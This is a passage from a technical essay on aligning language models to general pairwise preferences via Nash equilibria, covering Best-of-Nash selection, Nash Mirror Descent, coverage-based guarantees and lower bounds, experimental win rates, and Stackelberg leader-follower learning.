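Step 3 is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints use only sums of the unknowns with fixed weights. Standard software solves it exactly. The solution's worst win rate is one half, because this is the same symmetric game as before, restricted to the candidate answers.

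In the running example, the program finds the right mixture whenever its draws include A, B and C. If C is missing, the program returns A, and if B is missing, it returns C. Averaged over all possible draws, 10 answers give output probabilities of 0.23, 0.25 and 0.52 and a duality gap of 0.04. With 20 answers, the gap falls to 0.005.

Repeated draws of the same answer don't distort the result, because maximal lotteries are clone-consistent: adding copies of one candidate doesn't change the chances of the others. Borda scores lack this property. Replacing one draw of B with another draw of A can move the top score from A to C.

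Best-of-Nash has no KL penalty, whereas the game-theoretic training methods that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* discusses all aim for the penalised equilibrium. As with Best-of-N, only N limits the drift, so the danger of over-optimisation is the same. If the preference model's preferences follow a ranking, Best-of-Nash returns the top-ranked answer, as Best-of-N would. In the earlier example, a flawed reward model overrates a worthless 1% of answers. If the preference model had the same flaw, Best-of-Nash would fail in the same way as Best-of-N when N grows.

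### Nash Mirror Descent

Solving the linear program takes time that grows roughly as N^3.5. Nash Mirror Descent replaces it with a series of simple updates. It starts with equal probabilities for the N answers and keeps two policies, a slow one and a fast one. In each round, it:

1. scores every answer by its probability of beating the fast policy,
2. multiplies the slow policy's probabilities by exp(score/β) and rescales them,
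3. multiplies the result by exp(score/β) once more to get the next fast policy.

The second multiplication uses the latest scores as a prediction of the next round's scores. After T rounds, the program returns the average of all the fast policies, because individual policies may circle around the equilibrium.

Suppose the draws contain A, B and C once each. Against a policy that gives them equal probability, their scores are 0.57, 0.40 and 0.53. With β = 2, the next fast policy gives them probabilities of 0.36, 0.30 and 0.34. A gains most at first, but C's score rises as A becomes more common.

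Hosseini and colleagues show that after T rounds at β = 2, no sampled answer beats the average with probability above 1/2 + (2 log N + 1/2)/T under the preference model. For N = 64 answers, this bound is 0.59 after 100 rounds and 0.51 after 1,000.

Here β penalises KL divergence from the algorithm's own previous policy. Unlike the β in the tilted distribution, it sets the size of each step, so an operator can't use it to limit how far the final policy drifts from the reference model. This may also explain why the measured win rates hardly changed with β, which Hosseini and colleagues count as an advantage because there is nothing to tune. Their main experiments set β to 1, but the proof covers only values from 2 upwards.

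In the reported timings, the linear program's running time rose quickly as N grew, while Nash Mirror Descent's stayed almost the same. Both methods first need every pairwise comparison, which means 2,016 comparisons for 64 answers. The General Preference Model could compute these comparisons with only 64 network passes.

### How much the guarantees promise

Hosseini and colleagues bound the duality gap using two quantities. The first is the preference model's typical error ε, defined by

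ε² = E[(estimated P(y ≻ y') − true P(y ≻ y'))²]

with both answers drawn from the reference model. The second is universal coverage, the largest coverage coefficient that any policy can have:

C = max over π of Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y)

The policy that always returns the reference model's least likely answer reaches the maximum, so C is 1 divided by that answer's probability. In the running example, C is 1/0.2 = 5.

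With at least 4 × log(2/ε) × C draws, the gap is at most 3εC for Best-of-Nash and 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent. The proof compares the output with its strongest opponent. That opponent might not be among the draws, so the proof replaces it with an approximation that truncated rejection sampling can produce from them.

The guarantee is weak even for three replies. With a typical error of 0.05, it requires 74 draws and bounds the gap at 0.75, while the unmodified reference model already has a gap of 0.16.

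The Best-of-Nash guarantee is uninformative for real text. No gap can exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if 3εC is below 1. With the 64 draws that Hosseini and colleagues mostly used, meeting both conditions requires C to be below about 4.8. The rarest answer must then have a probability of at least 0.21, so the model can have at most four possible answers.

| Possible answers | C | Error ε needed for an informative bound | Draws needed |
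|---|---|---|---|
| Three replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 5 | below 0.067 | at least 69 |
| Ten choices between two equally likely tokens | 1,024 | below 0.0003 | about 36,000 or more |
| 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | at least 10^469 | practically zero | more than anyone could draw |

The problem appears in another form in Nash Mirror Descent, whose theorem sets the number of rounds to (2 log N + 1/2)/(εC), rounded up. For C = 1,024 and ε = 0.05, this is one round, so the program returns its starting point, an equal mixture of the draws. Drawing from this mixture is the same as taking an ordinary answer from the reference model. The theorem is still correct, because every policy satisfies its bound of 5εC = 256.

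The theory treats every wording as a separate answer and counts the rarest one even if nobody would want it. Huang and colleagues avoid this in their analysis of rewards by measuring the coverage of one comparison policy. This coverage can stay moderate even if the model could write many strange answers. A guarantee for Nash policies that grouped paraphrases or ignored poor answers might be much more useful.

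### Why errors matter more in pairs

Could a better algorithm escape the dependence on C? Hosseini and colleagues prove that none can in the worst case. For K equally likely answers, where C equals K, and for ε up to √2/(3K), every algorithm has a gap of at least

εC/(2√2)

on some problem. This grows at the same rate as the upper bounds, although the constants differ by a factor of about 8.5 for Best-of-Nash and 14 for Nash Mirror Descent.

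The corresponding bound for rewards grows only with the square root of coverage, because a reward model's squared error is averaged over fewer entries. If a reward model is wrong by d on one of K equally likely answers, then ε² = d²/K, so d = ε√K. A preference model covers K² ordered pairs. An error of d on one pair of answers affects two of these entries, one for each order, so ε² = 2d²/K² and d = εK/√2. With 100 answers and ε = 0.004, a reward could be wrong by 0.04 on one answer, while a preference could be wrong by 0.28 on one pair.

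The proof uses one such error. The preference model rates answer 1 slightly above all the others and rates the others as equal. In one world, answer 1 is the best and beats answer 2 by even more than the model predicts, while in the other world answer 2 beats answer 1. The model's predictions are the same in both worlds, so an algorithm can't use them to determine which answer to favour. With 100 answers and ε = 0.0047, the algorithm has a gap of at least 0.17 in one of the worlds.

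Neither world contains a strict cycle. Breaking the ties slightly could even give each world a complete ranking, and the bound would barely change. The difficulty therefore comes from allowing each pair its own probability, whether or not the preferences are cyclic. A Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow this. If answers 2 and 3 are equal and answer 1 beats answer 3, then answer 1 must beat answer 2 by the same amount, so one could detect the error from the other comparisons.

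The construction also makes all answers equally likely, so it doesn't show that a bad answer with a probability of one in a billion must make the problem hard. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that aligning to general preferences is fundamentally harder than aligning to rewards. Their proof supports this for the dependence on coverage of good answers, but not for the use of universal coverage.

### What the experiments found

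Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets: TLDR (summaries), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generated 64 answers per prompt, and a preference model of the same size compared them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the chosen answer against a reference answer from the dataset twice, swapping the order of the two answers. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a draw, which counts as half a win. The last column is a baseline that uses the same comparisons but returns the answer with the highest Borda score.

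| Dataset | Reference model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

All three selection rules clearly improve on the reference model. The differences among them are small (Borda is 0.9 to 3.1 points behind Best-of-Nash) and could be due to chance, since there were only 100 prompts.

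Hosseini and colleagues examined why the results were so close. In 73.8% of the samples of 64 answers, the answer with the highest Borda score was also a Condorcet winner according to the preference model. The Nash policy then returns that answer with certainty, so the two rules agree. They argue that this agreement is a property of the data and doesn't make the equilibrium redundant, because Borda scores have no guarantee in the remaining samples. That is fair in theory, but any advantage of the equilibrium would have to come from those remaining samples, and they don't report win rates for them separately.

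The high share of Condorcet winners suggests a procedure that needs fewer comparisons. Comparing two answers, keeping the winner and comparing it with the next answer takes 63 comparisons to find the only possible Condorcet winner among 64 answers. Checking it against the answers it hasn't yet been compared with takes at most 62 more. If it beats them all, it is exactly what Best-of-Nash would return, after at most 125 comparisons instead of 2,016. The program needs the full set only when the check fails. Hosseini and colleagues leave the question of which pairs to compare to future work.

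In another test, Hosseini and colleagues compared Best-of-Nash with ordinary Best-of-N. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the same HelpSteer2 comparisons. With 128 answers per prompt, the reference model had a win rate of 47%, Best-of-N 64% and Best-of-Nash 68%. The two methods differ in both the model that judges the answers and the rule that selects one. Borda scores also did well with a pairwise model, so the four-point advantage of Best-of-Nash may come from the pairwise model rather than the equilibrium.

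Comparisons with trained models also favour decoding-time selection, with some qualifications. On TLDR, Best-of-Nash with enough draws matched a version of the Llama 3 model fine-tuned with DPO. Hosseini and colleagues left out HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback as unfair because the DPO model had been trained on them, so it was compared only on a dataset it hadn't been trained on.

They also trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Nash-MD for one pass through HelpSteer2. The reference model had a win rate of 34.2%, Best-of-Nash 50.5% and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0%. The trained model's win rate is 41.5% in the paper's table and 40.5% in its text. The first figure matches the table's 14% wins and 55% draws if a draw counts as half a win. One short training run on a very small model is a weak test of training. The trained model also writes only one answer per prompt, while Best-of-Nash and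 Nash Mirror Descent need 64.

The choice of model that writes the answers affected win rates more clearly than the choice of preference model. On TLDR, the 0.4-billion-parameter preference model PairRM gave win rates similar to those of the 8-billion-parameter one. Among the models that write the answers, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had much lower win rates than the two larger ones.

### What a fixed opponent can reveal

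These experiments all measure the win rate against one reference answer per prompt, not the duality gap. The Nash policy doesn't maximise this win rate. In the running example, it wins exactly half the time against B, while always answering A wins 90% of the time. A test with B as the fixed opponent would therefore rank always answering A, which has a duality gap of 0.40, far above the Nash policy, which has a gap of zero.

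A win rate below one half proves that some opponent wins more often. If one accepts the judge's verdicts, the reference model's 23.9% on UltraFeedback implies an average gap of at least 0.52, and the 48.8% for Best-of-Nash implies a gap of at least 0.02. Best-of-Nash therefore removed most of the weakness that this opponent could exploit. On TLDR, the reference model already won more than half the time, so the rise to 73.5% shows better summaries but gives no evidence about distance from the equilibrium.

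Munos and colleagues compared their trained summarisation models head to head, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The results show how much a comparison against a single opponent can miss. Each row of the table gives one model's win rates against three opponents.

| Model | Against the starting model | Against the RLHF model | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to beat the starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% | 16.3% |
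| RLHF | 99.0% | 50.0% | 40.2% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| Nash-MD, small share of the starting model in the opponent | 98.2% | 59.8% | 50.0% |

RLHF did slightly better than Nash-MD against the starting model, but Nash-MD beat RLHF when the two were compared directly. Munos and colleagues caution that comparing RLHF with the Nash methods isn't fair, because the methods rely on different learned models. They also say they didn't tune each method carefully.

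For decoding-time methods, a similar test would compare Best-of-Nash, Borda Best-of-N and ordinary Best-of-N head to head under an independent judge. One could also compare the output with every other sampled answer and record the strongest opponent. This would still underestimate the true gap if a better opponent exists outside the sample, but it would measure the quantity the theory is about.

### Answering a first answer

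When preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy randomises among answers, which some operators may not want. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) instead let the players move in turn. A Leader answers first, and a Follower sees that answer and tries to give one that the judge prefers. The name comes from Stackelberg's economic model, in which firms also move in turn.

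Without a KL penalty, neither player needs to randomise. The Leader chooses the answer that loses least often to its strongest rival. In the running example this is C, which loses to B 60% of the time, while A loses to C 70% of the time and B loses to A 90% of the time. The Follower replies to C with B, to B with A and to A with C. Always answering C has a duality gap of 0.2, so the Leader gives up some protection against strong opponents to be consistent.

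Pásztor and colleagues are most interested in what happens when a user rejects the first answer. If users fall into three equal groups whose rankings form a symmetric cycle, two independent draws from the Nash policy include a given user's favourite answer 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. With a Leader and a Follower, the chances are 67% and 100%, because the Follower gives a new answer each time. However, sampling from the Nash policy without repeating answers achieves the same chances.

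In their experiments, one model serves as both Leader and Follower. As Follower, it receives the Leader's answer with an instruction to improve it. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on prompts from HelpSteer2, using a preference model built from the same dataset. A preference model of the same kind also scored the results. The Leader's answers tied with those of a Nash-MD model. The Follower's revisions beat the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time and the Nash-MD model's answers 59.4% of the time.

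The Follower could also improve answers from models it hadn't trained with. Its revisions won 80% of the time against answers from the original Qwen model and 60% against those from the Nash-MD model. When the Nash-MD model received the same instruction to improve its own answers, its revisions won only 49% of the time, so the gain depends on training for revision.

With an 8-billion-parameter version, revision raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 35.0% to 44.6%. But accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, fell from 71.7% to 61.9%.

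Stackelberg learning requires training, so it isn't a pure decoding method. But a trained Follower needs only the text of the first answer, so it can be used with a model that customers can access only through an API. An operator could also imitate the two roles without training by sampling N answers and comparing all pairs. The operator would first return the answer whose worst loss rate against any other answer is lowest. If the user rejects it, the operator would return the answer that beats it most often.

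### Could a program do this token by token?

Best-of-Nash, Nash Mirror Descent and the Leader and Follower work with complete answers. Guided decoding would need a score for each answer against a fixed opponent, most naturally the equilibrium itself.

This fails for the plain Nash policy, even if we know that policy exactly. In the running example, A, B and C all score the same against it, so reweighting by these scores leaves the reference model unchanged.

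The penalised equilibrium doesn't have this problem, because it is the reference model reweighted by each answer's win rate against the equilibrium itself. At β = 0.1, the token rule has a 0.52 probability of generating the first token, which A and B share. After that token, it continues to A about three quarters of the time.

The difficulty is finding the equilibrium before decoding starts. A program could approximate it by drawing complete answers, solving the penalised game among them and keeping the result as a fixed pool of opponents. It would then need to estimate each prefix's soft value against that pool, which differs for every prompt. Since the program has already drawn and compared complete answers by then, token-by-token guidance is worthwhile only if it produces better answers than those in the pool. The training-time methods avoid this work by storing the equilibrium in the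 model's weights. A model trained with Nash-MD decodes in the ordinary way, but it needs retraining whenever the preferences change.
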